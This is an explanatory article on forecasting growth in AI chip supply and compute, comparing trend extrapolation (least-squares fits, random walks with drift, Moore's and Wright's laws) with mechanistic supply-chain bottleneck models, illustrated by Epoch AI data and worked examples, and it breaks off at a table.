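# Forecasting AI hardware and compute growth: extrapolated trends and mechanistic models

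## What is being forecast, and what are the two ways of forecasting it?

Forecasts of AI compute estimate how much computing power will be available in a future year to train and run AI systems. Most of that power comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia is the largest seller, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, needs more chips as use grows. The supply of chips therefore limits how many experiments researchers can run, how large a model they can train and how many people can use it. Electricity utilities, chip manufacturers, governments that control chip exports and researchers who try to predict when future AI systems will arrive all have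 to estimate that supply years ahead.

### The quantities

A headline about "AI compute" may refer to any of six quantities, which grow at different rates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, publishes data on all of them.

Shipments are the chips, or their computing power, sold in a period. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in shipments at about 2.5x a year since 2024. The installed stock is all the computing power in service on a given date. In January 2026 it exceeded the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Estimates of the stock based on sales are somewhat higher than the stock in use, because delivered chips may go unused until a data centre is ready.

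The compute of a training run is the total number of operations it uses. Epoch AI estimates that this has grown about 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, which is faster than chip sales have grown. Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while, because a developer can give one run a larger share of its chips or let the run last longer. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the Colossus 1 data centre in September 2024 to 300,000 at an Amazon site used by Anthropic in June 2025. One company's decision about what to build can change this record without much effect on the world total.

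Forecasts also cover spending and power, and both figures can be misread because it isn't always clear what they include. Chip prices leave out servers, networks and buildings, and chip power ratings leave out cooling and other overheads. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the combined power rating of its chips. Power also grows more slowly than compute when newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold each year, by Epoch AI's estimate.

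For a single company, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, and a developer that rents its chips may use a lot of compute while owning little.

### Units and growth rates

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data centre in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Suppose 100,000 chips each sustain 4×10^14 FLOP/s. Together they run at 4×10^19 FLOP/s, and in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) they do about 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take this cluster about 145 days.

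Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. (An 8-bit format stores each number in eight binary digits, which is imprecise but now common in AI work.) Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

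Growth appears in the literature either as a growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, or as a doubling time. With g for the growth factor and T for the doubling time in months:

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g, and g = 2^(12/T)

Growth of 2.5x a year means doubling about every nine months, while doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3x a year. This difference compounds, so over five years a quantity grows about 98x at the slower rate and about 380x at the faster one.

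### Flow and stock

Shipments are a flow, and the installed stock is their running total minus the chips owners have retired. In the made-up series below, shipments grow 2.5x a year for three years and then stop growing, and owners retire no chips.

| Year | Shipments (thousand H100-equivalents) | Growth of shipments | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 8 | – |
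| 2 | 20 | 2.5x | 28 | 3.5x |
| 3 | 50 | 2.5x | 78 | 2.8x |
| 4 | 125 | 2.5x | 203 | 2.6x |
| 5 | 125 | 1.0x | 328 | 1.6x |

When shipments grow at a constant rate, the stock grows faster than that at first, then slows towards the same rate. In year 5 sales are flat, yet the stock still grows by 62%. A slowdown therefore appears first in sales, and a forecaster who watches only the stock will notice it late. There was a similar gap in the real figures for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in H100-equivalents, while newly installed compute grew 2.7x on the year before.

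Retirements hardly matter during fast growth because most chips in the stock are new. In year 4 of the table, the last two years' shipments make up 175,000 of the 203,000 units. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its sales data for this reason. This simplification would fail if shipments stopped growing. With flat shipments of 125,000 a year and a working life of five years, the stock would level off at 625,000, and every new chip would replace an old one.

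### Spending and performance per dollar

One identity connects the money to the machines:

compute bought = spending × performance per dollar

The growth factors multiply in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. At that pace, purchases of compute can grow 2.5x a year while spending grows only 1.7x (2.5 divided by 1.49). If performance per dollar did not improve, spending would also have to grow 2.5x a year.

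Although the identity holds by definition and predicts nothing by itself, it is useful for splitting one growth rate into two that have different causes. Budgets depend on revenue, borrowing and expectations, while performance per dollar depends on chip design and the seller's prices. A shortage that lets Nvidia raise its prices lowers performance per dollar even if chips are no slower. The 49% is also an average weighted by spending, so Nvidia's expensive chips dominate it, and a buyer of Google's chips may have seen a different rate.

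### How analysts estimate chip sales

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so the historical series that forecasters extend are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the "Compute" revenue the company reports each quarter, which totalled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, up from $38.9 billion the year before. It assumes that 95–99% of this revenue comes from hardware. It then divides the revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's managers tell investors. For example, they said the new Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of data centre compute revenue in one quarter of 2025. Finally, it divides each model's revenue by an average price to estimate the number of chips sold.

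Price is a weak point in this method. The 2024 price range for Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, is $25,000 to $32,000, so revenue of $10 billion could correspond to anywhere from about 310,000 to 400,000 chips. The price is uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and an eight-chip H100 server can cost 38% more than the eight chips alone.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model, which estimates shipments from revenue and press reports on prices, gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too many and 15% too few. That is a good result for this method, but the comparison is not a fully independent test, because Epoch had adjusted its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly based on the same disclosure.

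Epoch uses different methods for other companies. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch works from Broadcom's revenue and a model of what each chip costs to make. For Amazon it relies mainly on a company disclosure about one chip, Trainium2, and for Huawei on counts by outside analysts. In most of the resulting 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Such errors affect growth rates less than levels. Assuming a price that is 10% too high every year doesn't change the growth factor, but an error that changes from year to year makes part of the measured growth an artefact.

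### Why the unit matters

Two product lines from the last quarter of 2023, in Epoch AI's estimates, show how far a comparison depends on the unit.

| | Nvidia H100/H200 | Google TPU v5e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 422,000 | 388,000 | 1.1 |
| H100-equivalents | 422,000 | 77,000 | 5.5 |
| Rated chip power (MW) | 296 | 87 | 3.4 |
| Cost (billion dollars) | 10.6 | 1.05 | 10 |

Google and Nvidia were nearly equal in number of chips, but Nvidia was ten times larger by cost. Some of the cost difference is due to accounting, since Google pays a supplier for chips it designs itself, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's full margin.

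H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical calculating speed, but much of the work of inference is moving data between memory and processor. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes that the model already has a context of 262,000 tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes) in memory and that each request adds about 1,000 more. The score therefore depends on the size and speed of a chip's memory and on the links between chips, as well as on calculating speed.

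Measured growth depended heavily on the choice of unit. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6x (90% range 4.2x to 5.1x), while their peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6x. Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up half of the peak compute in mid-2026 but about 73% of the inference capacity. One GB300, a late Blackwell model, has the same inference capacity on the index as eight of the older H200s.

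Over three years, these two rates would give a 97-fold increase on one measure and an 18-fold increase on the other, for the same chips. There are good reasons not to extend the higher rate. iXBT reports that the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3x as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the capacity sold was already growing more slowly than the total installed. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should bring a gain of about 2.2x per chip over the GB300, compared with 8x for the previous step. The index also relies on computed throughput, and the GB300 reached only about half of the computed figure in a test with the model Kimi K3.

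### Extrapolation and mechanism

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past values of a quantity and extends the curve into the future, without modelling what causes the quantity to change. A mechanistic model computes the quantity from the inputs, capacities, delays and decisions that produce it.

In the made-up example above, shipments over four years were 8, 20, 50 and 125 thousand units. An extrapolator sees that they grew 2.5x a year and forecasts about 312 thousand for year 5. A mechanistic modeller instead estimates how many units the factories can make that year. Suppose there will be enough processors for 400 thousand units, enough packaging capacity (packaging joins processor and memory in one unit) for 300 thousand, and enough memory for 220 thousand. Every unit needs all three, so memory is the bottleneck and the forecast is 220 thousand.

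The extrapolation needs only the sales record. It also reflects causes that nobody has listed, such as new suppliers or larger budgets, as long as their combined effect on sales follows the same pattern as before. The mechanistic forecast can account for a shortage before it affects sales, but it will be too low if the modeller has overlooked a second source of memory.

Epoch AI's study of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 is an example of extrapolation. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5x a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year. It then projected what the largest machine would look like if these trends continued.

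Most real forecasts mix the two methods. In the example, the modeller may know the memory figure for year 5 because the production lines already exist or are under construction. No company has announced anything for year 8, so the modeller will probably assume that memory capacity grows at its past rate. The mechanistic model then relies on an extrapolated trend for one of its inputs.

Even a mechanistic model that covers a short period can rely on extrapolation. Epoch AI's model of chip components estimates how much processor, packaging and memory capacity each chip designer consumed in 2024 and 2025. Because chips use up components in the quarter before they are sold, the model needs sales for early 2026, which Epoch extrapolated from the 2025 trajectory for Google and Amazon. For packaging capacity, Epoch drew straight lines between year-end estimates. Extrapolation can also rely on modeling.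 Nvidia's chip shipments, for example, are estimated by dividing revenue by assumed prices, so a trend line fitted to them depends on those assumptions.

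## How does a fitted curve become a forecast, and how wide should its error range be?

A trend extrapolation usually starts from a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line on this graph, so a forecaster can measure the slope and extend the line. The error range is harder to choose because it depends on what the forecaster assumes about deviations from the line and how long they last.

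### Fitting a line to the logarithm

Let y_t be the natural logarithm of the compute sold in quarter t. The model is

y_t = a + b·t + e_t

where e_t is the quarter's deviation from the line. The method of least squares chooses a and b so that the squared deviations add up to as little as possible, which gives

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y_t − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t̄ and ȳ are averages. The slope b is the growth per quarter in logarithms, and e^(4b) is the annual growth factor.

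Epoch AI fits chip sales in this way, and its table of sales by chip and quarter is detailed enough to repeat the fit. Excluding the partial quarters at either end, total sales rose from about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. A line fitted to the natural logarithms of the 14 quarterly totals has a slope of 0.341 per quarter, so the annual growth factor is e^1.365, or 3.9.

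The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error of the slope:

SE(b) = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the typical size of a deviation. In this series s is 0.217, meaning that sales in a typical quarter were 20–25% away from the line. The standard error is 0.0144, and the 90% interval for annual growth runs from 3.5x to 4.3x. With evenly spaced data the denominator grows quickly as the series lengthens. Twice as many quarters with the same scatter would make the standard error almost three times smaller, so a long series gives a narrow interval almost automatically.

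The calculation assumes that the deviations are independent, but here they clearly aren't. Sales were below the line for three quarters from mid-2022, above it for the next eight, and below it again in the last two. By the third quarter of 2025 the line was 31% above actual sales, so a forecast that extends the line from that point starts 31% too high.

### A random walk with drift

In the straight-line model, a bad quarter has no lasting effect, because the forecast for the next quarter is still on the line. Some shocks to chip sales behave like this. If a product launch slips by a month, sales move into the next quarter. Other shocks have lasting effects. If a buyer cancels a data centre, or a chip designer signs up a large new customer, later growth starts from a different level.

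Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, proposed a model for lasting shocks, the random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each value is the previous value plus an average step μ (the drift) and a random shock n_t with standard deviation σ. The forecast starts from the latest observed value and adds the estimated average step once for each period ahead. With m past steps, the estimated average step is the last logarithm minus the first, divided by m.

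Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. Shocks between now and the forecast date add up, and τ independent shocks have a variance of τσ². The estimate of the drift is also imprecise, because it averages only m noisy steps and so has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast multiplies that estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Together:

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. For longer horizons, uncertainty about the growth rate matters more than future shocks.

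Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, forecasting from past dates with only the data available then and comparing the results with what followed. The random walk was more accurate on average than a regression on time, especially at short horizons. Once they scaled each technology's errors by its volatility and by the formula, the errors followed nearly the same distribution for all technologies and horizons. A forecaster with a short record can therefore use other technologies' errors to help estimate the error range. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond put the probability that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level at roughly 5%.

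### A worked example

Suppose compute sold per quarter has grown 2.5x a year over ten quarterly steps, and σ is 0.15. The average step is then (ln 2.5)/4 = 0.229, and sales grow by between 8% and 46% in about two quarters out of three.

A four-year forecast has τ = 16. The central estimate is 2.5^4, or about 39x. The variance is 0.15² × (16 + 256/10) = 0.936, so the standard deviation is 0.967. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. That distance is 1.59 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 4.9 in either direction.

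| Horizon | Central forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5x | 1.4x to 4.5x |
| 2 years | 6.3x | 2.5x to 16x |
| 4 years | 39x | 8x to 190x |

The last range corresponds to average growth of between 1.7x and 3.7x a year. Few people would call that an extreme disagreement about the growth rate, but over four years it compounds into a 24-fold range for the quantity, which looks almost too wide to be useful.

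The central figure is a median, so an outcome is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is higher, at about 62x, because the highest outcomes are much further from the median than the lowest. A planner who wants average demand therefore needs the mean, while one who wants to know which side of a threshold is more likely needs the median.

Using 40 past steps instead of ten narrows the four-year range to 12x–126x. More data could narrow it only to 15x–105x, because future shocks would remain even if the growth rate were known perfectly.

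Published forecasts often omit the error range. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report that the world has about 20 million AI chips and that the number should double roughly every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Over ten quarters, the assumptions above give a central estimate of a 9.9x increase in quarterly sales, with a 90% range of 3.3x to 30x. The range for the total number of installed chips would be somewhat narrower, because that total includes chips already in place. Also, Epoch AI's nine-month doubling is in computing power, not the number of chips.

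### Where the noise estimate comes from

The range depends heavily on σ, and 0.15 is an assumption. In Epoch's table, the standard deviation of the quarterly steps is about 0.09 since the start of 2024 and about 0.19 since mid-2022. With ten past steps, a σ of 0.09 would give a four-year range of 15x–100x around the same 39x, and a σ of 0.19 would give 5x–290x.

The lower value is probably too low, because real shipments are likely to be more uneven than Epoch AI's series. Companies' reporting periods don't always match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes that sales are spread evenly within each period. For Huawei and Amazon, the table repeats the same estimate over several quarters.

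Other technologies offer a rough comparison. In Farmer and Lafond's mostly yearly data, σ is 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, a common type of memory chip. A quarterly σ of 0.15 corresponds to 0.30 a year if the shocks are independent, which is well within this group. However, Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to be noisier. Their fitted line would give a yearly σ of about 0.7 for a quantity changing by 2.5x a year. They fitted the line to cost data, and chip sales may not follow it, but it is a reason to doubt any error range much narrower than the one in the example.

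A forecaster who estimates σ from the same ten steps must also allow for error in that estimate. Student's t distribution, which has wider tails, then replaces the normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated σ², rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 9/7 for m = 10. The 90% range becomes 6.6x–230x.

Correlated shocks matter more. If a strong quarter tends to follow another strong quarter, shocks pile up instead of cancelling out, and the past record contains less independent information about the average step. Farmer and Lafond extend their model to cover this case:

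y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

The parameter θ sets how much of one period's shock v carries over into the next step. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the steps still have a standard deviation of 0.15. Neighbouring steps then have a correlation of 0.4.

| Assumption about quarterly noise | Four-year 90% range |
|---|---|
| Independent, σ known | 8x to 190x |
| Independent, σ estimated from ten steps | 6.6x to 230x |
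| Correlated (θ = 0.5), σ known | 4.9x to 310x |
| Correlated (θ = 0.5), σ estimated | 3.9x to 390x |

The last row is approximate because Farmer and Lafond's formula for that case is accurate only with more than about 30 steps. They point out that averaging within a period can produce positive correlation, and spreading sales evenly, as Epoch does, probably has a similar effect. Errors in estimated prices can instead make neighbouring steps negatively correlated. If Epoch's figure for one quarter is too high, growth into that quarter looks too fast and growth out of it too slow. The formula that assumes independent noise then makes the range too wide.

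All four rows assume that shocks are normally distributed and that the average step stays constant. The second assumption is riskier for AI chips.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond worked with a generalised form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the generalised form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

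cost at time t = initial cost × e^(μt), with μ negative

Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 paper by Theodore Wright on aircraft costs, links cost to experience. Each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all units ever made, lowers the unit cost by a constant percentage:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

The two laws imply different policies. Under Wright's law, a government or company that buys more units now makes later units cheaper. Under Moore's law the cost falls with the calendar, and extra purchases change nothing. It would therefore be useful to know which law holds, but the data rarely settle it, because production of a successful technology often grows exponentially. If cumulative production is Q₀e^(rt), Wright's law becomes

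cost = B × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wrt)

This is Moore's law with μ = −wr. Any set of costs that fits one equation also fits the other.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when production growth changes. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%, and cumulative production grows 2.5x a year, both laws predict that costs fall by about 26% a year. In the earlier stock and flow example, shipments level off in year 5 and cumulative production rises only 1.6x. Wright's law then predicts a 14% fall in cost, while Moore's law still predicts 26%. Forecasters who include a sales slowdown in their AI compute projections should state which law they use for chip prices, because under Wright's law the slowdown also reduces the gains in performance per dollar.

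### What the hindcasts found

Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several alternatives on 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their main result, that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster at longer horizons. Farmer and Lafond describe the two laws as roughly tied for first place. They also criticise the test for using regressions on time, which gave less accurate short-term forecasts than the random walk.

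A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), put Moore's law and Wright's law into comparable random-walk form and compared their errors case by case. In the vast majority of cases the errors had the same sign and a similar size, so when one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too. Agreement between the two therefore adds little confidence to a forecast.

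Other tests give similar results, though each is limited. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors in computer processors from 1970 to 2014, then forecast the next four years. All the actual values fell inside their prediction intervals. But four years is short compared with the more than four decades of data behind the forecast, and the test couldn't show whether the intervals were far too wide. The review also covers a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and models based on the two laws tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

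These results only partly apply to AI compute, because most of them, including all of Farmer and Lafond's, concern unit costs. Farmer and Lafond chose costs because they had the data and could compare them across technologies. They kept only the 53 of 66 technologies that showed a statistically significant improvement, and dropped the others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Their tests therefore measure how well extrapolation works for technologies that did improve, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a new technology will.

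Quantities sold depend on much more than technical progress. The identity from the first section splits the 39-fold increase into growth in performance per dollar and growth in spending. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, it will grow about 5-fold over four years, and spending would have to grow about 8-fold. The hindcasts on unit costs offer some support for extending the performance-per-dollar trend, which resembles the series they tested, but they provide no evidence about whether companies will spend eight times as much.

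### How the window changes the answer

Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* series on 9 January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. Its fit to quarterly sales since 2022 gave growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate of about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

Growth of 3.3x a year compounds to 119x over four years, while 2.5x a year compounds to 39x. Most of this threefold difference comes from whether the fit includes 2023. Both annual rates are correct averages for the periods they cover.

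The quarterly table behind the earlier estimate shows the same effect. The rates below were calculated from the totals used above, first by fitting a least-squares line and then by the random-walk method, which uses only the first and last quarters.

| Quarters included | Growth a year, fitted line | Growth a year, first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9x | 3.4x |
| Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 6.7x | 5.9x |
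| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.7x | 2.6x |

Two standard methods give four-year forecasts of 137x and 235x when applied to the whole period. They nearly agree for the period since 2024, when growth was steadier.

The fitted 3.9x is also higher than Epoch's 3.3x. Revisions may explain some of the gap, since the estimates in the table date from 28 January, almost three weeks after Epoch announced its result. Partial quarters may explain more, since the table's figures for the last quarter of 2025 cover only part of Nvidia's and Google's sales and none of AMD's. If a forecaster includes this quarter and the partial first quarter of 2022, the fitted rate drops to 3.4x. The first-to-last method is even more sensitive to partial quarters. From early 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, it gives growth of only 1.3x a year, because the missing sales look like a steep drop.

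Coverage also changes within the window. Epoch AI's records start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so recorded sales jump in the first quarter of 2024 partly because three more companies enter the data. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal, saying these companies made less than 10% of chips at that time, but in its own table they account for about 25% of the H100-equivalents sold that quarter. A fit to Nvidia and Google alone gives growth of 3.6x a year instead of 3.9x.

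Epoch AI also found that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3x a year, in data going back to 2020. This rate describes the installed stock of one company's chips over a longer period, so it should not be averaged with the other two rates.

Every choice of window has a drawback. A short window describes current conditions but contains few steps, which makes the term τ²/m in the error formula large. A long window makes this term smaller, but only if average growth was the same throughout. Chip sales since 2022 don't meet that condition. Nvidia's sales in H100-equivalents rose by 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, and total sales then grew almost sixfold in a year.

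### Why the interval missed the slowdown

The later estimate of 2.5x lies outside the 90% interval that Epoch reported nine months earlier. Epoch may still have calculated the interval correctly. It came from the standard error of the slope, which measures how precisely the data determine one constant growth rate over the period of the fit. It doesn't allow for the growth rate changing later.

Annual growth of 2.7x to 4.1x compounds to between 53x and 283x over four years, and the newer trend implies 39x, which is below that range. The refitted table has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its 90% interval for the whole period, 3.5x to 4.3x, excludes the 2.7x that fits the second half of the data. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier studies which found that prediction intervals based on a model's past deviations tend to be too narrow.

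A change of regime is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, and it shifts the average step. There are good reasons to think 2023 was an unusual regime. Nvidia had launched the H100 in late 2022, and Epoch AI notes that H100 sales rose massively in 2023 while sales of the older A100 declined. Epoch AI links the surge to demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Supply could respond because much of the necessary industry already existed. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), from the commentator's newsletter Second Thoughts, says that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, and that factories could switch capacity to AI designs. Once most of the capacity that can be switched is making AI chips, further growth requires new capacity.

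Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the result is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next chip generation. A moderate slowdown could also produce this result, since only large changes can be detected in a short, noisy series. Forecasters can therefore assume that growth stays at 2.5x, but the data don't confirm it.

Farmer and Lafond's error estimates partly account for changes in trend, at least for costs, because their data contain several clear breaks and their hindcast errors include the effects. They conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make costs unforecastable. They also note that if the average step varies over time, squared errors can grow faster than τ², in which case the simple formula would understate the error at long horizons.

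A forecaster can allow for a possible change of regime by giving the future growth rate its own uncertainty. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example judges that growth over the next four years may settle at a new rate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. This puts about a two-thirds probability on a new rate between 1.9x and 3.4x a year. It adds (4 × 0.3)² = 1.44 to a variance of 0.936, and the four-year range widens from 8x–190x to about 3x–490x. Most of the variance now comes from the forecaster's judgment, not from a regression. A forecaster can argue for a smaller standard deviation, for instance because chipmakers have already committed to new factories, but leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero.

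### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) contained the best-known extrapolated trend in the field. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year, for a total increase of more than 300,000x. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would have produced only a 7x increase. OpenAI wrote that as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the time, but it did not issue a dated forecast.

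The data points were records or near-records. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the analysis's central chart, shows selected results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough information available to estimate it. The series ends with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. When a line is fitted to a few selected projects, the last point strongly influences its slope, and one developer's decision to make an exceptional effort can be mistaken for a general rate of growth.

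Later data show slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. GPT-4 and Grok 4 allow a simple check. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The figure for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 5×10^26. That is an increase of about 24x in 28 months, which corresponds to a doubling every six months. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from GPT-4 onwards, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 6×10^27 FLOP, more than twelve times as much as Grok 4.

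The performance of AI supercomputers grew more slowly still, at 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes this to annual increases of 1.6x in the number of chips and 1.6x in performance per chip. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity, but incomplete coverage is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.5x and 11.5x.

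If performance per dollar improved by 49% a year and runs did not get longer, sustaining the 2018 trend of 11.5x growth a year would require spending per run to rise about 7.7x annually. At that rate, a run that cost $1 million in 2018 would be followed by one that cost around $27 billion in 2023.

An error range based on the random walk would probably have missed the slowdown too. For a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the error variance is 10σ², where σ is the standard deviation of yearly changes in the natural logarithm. If growth fell from 11.5x to 5x a year, the value after five years would be about 65 times lower than the central forecast. A 90% range would have included that outcome only if σ was at least 0.8. Among the 66 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table, only DNA sequencing was that volatile.

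## How does a model of the chip supply chain work?

A model of the chip supply chain forecasts chip output from the supply of the scarcest input. The modeller needs to know the production steps, how much of each input suppliers can provide, and how much of that goes into AI chips.

### From wafer to rack

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, using lithography machines that project each layer's pattern onto it with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A fab's tools limit its wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production each month. Manufacturers label their process generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. Leading AI chips use the 5 nm and 3 nm generations. TSMC, a Taiwanese company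 that makes chips that other companies design, has about 90% of world capacity for these generations, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

A finished wafer holds many separate pieces of circuitry, or dies. Large dies are expensive because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect, which lowers the yield, the fraction of dies that pass testing. Yields are typically 50–85% for advanced chips.

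SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking DRAM chips. Advanced packaging then joins the memory to the processor dies. In CoWoS, TSMC's version, the memory and dies sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer with wiring dense enough to carry data between them at very high speed. If packaging fails, the dies and memory on the interposer are wasted.

After final testing, other companies build the chips into servers, and the servers into racks with networking and cooling equipment. The racks then need data-centre space with enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a build time of two years or less for some gigawatt-scale sites. A model that stops at the finished chip forecasts shipments, not compute in service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on the inputs to leading AI chips, leaves out servers, networks, power and buildings.

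### The minimum formula

For each input i, let C be the capacity per period, a the share that goes to AI chips, y the yield, and n the amount that one chip needs. The number of chips N that manufacturers can deliver in period t is

N(t) = min over i of [ C_i(t − L_i) × a_i × y_i / n_i ]

L_i is the delay between using an input and selling the finished chip. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks for logic wafers, which carry the processors, and eight weeks for packaging and HBM. The yield must include losses at later stages, because a processor that passes its own test but fails in packaging has still used part of a wafer.

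Because every chip needs all the inputs, expanding anything except the bottleneck adds nothing to output.

### A worked example

Epoch AI's component estimates run to the last quarter of 2025. Suppose every AI chip in that quarter was an Nvidia B300, a late Blackwell model with two processor dies and 288 GB of HBM.

The world supply of wafers in the 5 nm family, which the B300 uses, was about 640,000. Phones and other products also use these wafers, so suppose AI chips can get a quarter of them. About 60 B300 dies fit on a wafer. With a yield of 70%, 42 of them work, enough for 21 chips with two dies each. If 90% of chips survive packaging, each wafer produces about 19.

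Packaging capacity was about 200,000 wafers in the quarter, based on the year-end figures Epoch uses. About 16 B300 packages should fit on each wafer, and about 14 of them are usable.

Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars, and the world market in that quarter was about $11.2 billion. Epoch also estimates that a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip with 192 GB of HBM, costs around $6,400 to produce, half of it for memory. Memory therefore costs about $17 per gigabyte, or $4,800 for a B300. Packaging losses raise this to about $5,300 per finished chip.

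| Input | Supply in the quarter | Share available to AI | Finished chips per unit | Chips possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 640,000 | 25% | 18.9 per wafer | 3.0 million |
| Packaging wafers | 200,000 | 100% | 14.4 per wafer | 2.9 million |
| HBM | $11.2 billion | 100% | 1 per $5,300 | 2.1 million |

The shares, yields and numbers of dies and packages per wafer are illustrative assumptions. With these values, memory is the bottleneck and output is 2.1 million chips. Most of these would reach customers in the first quarter of 2026 because of the manufacturing delays.

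| Change | Output | Bottleneck |
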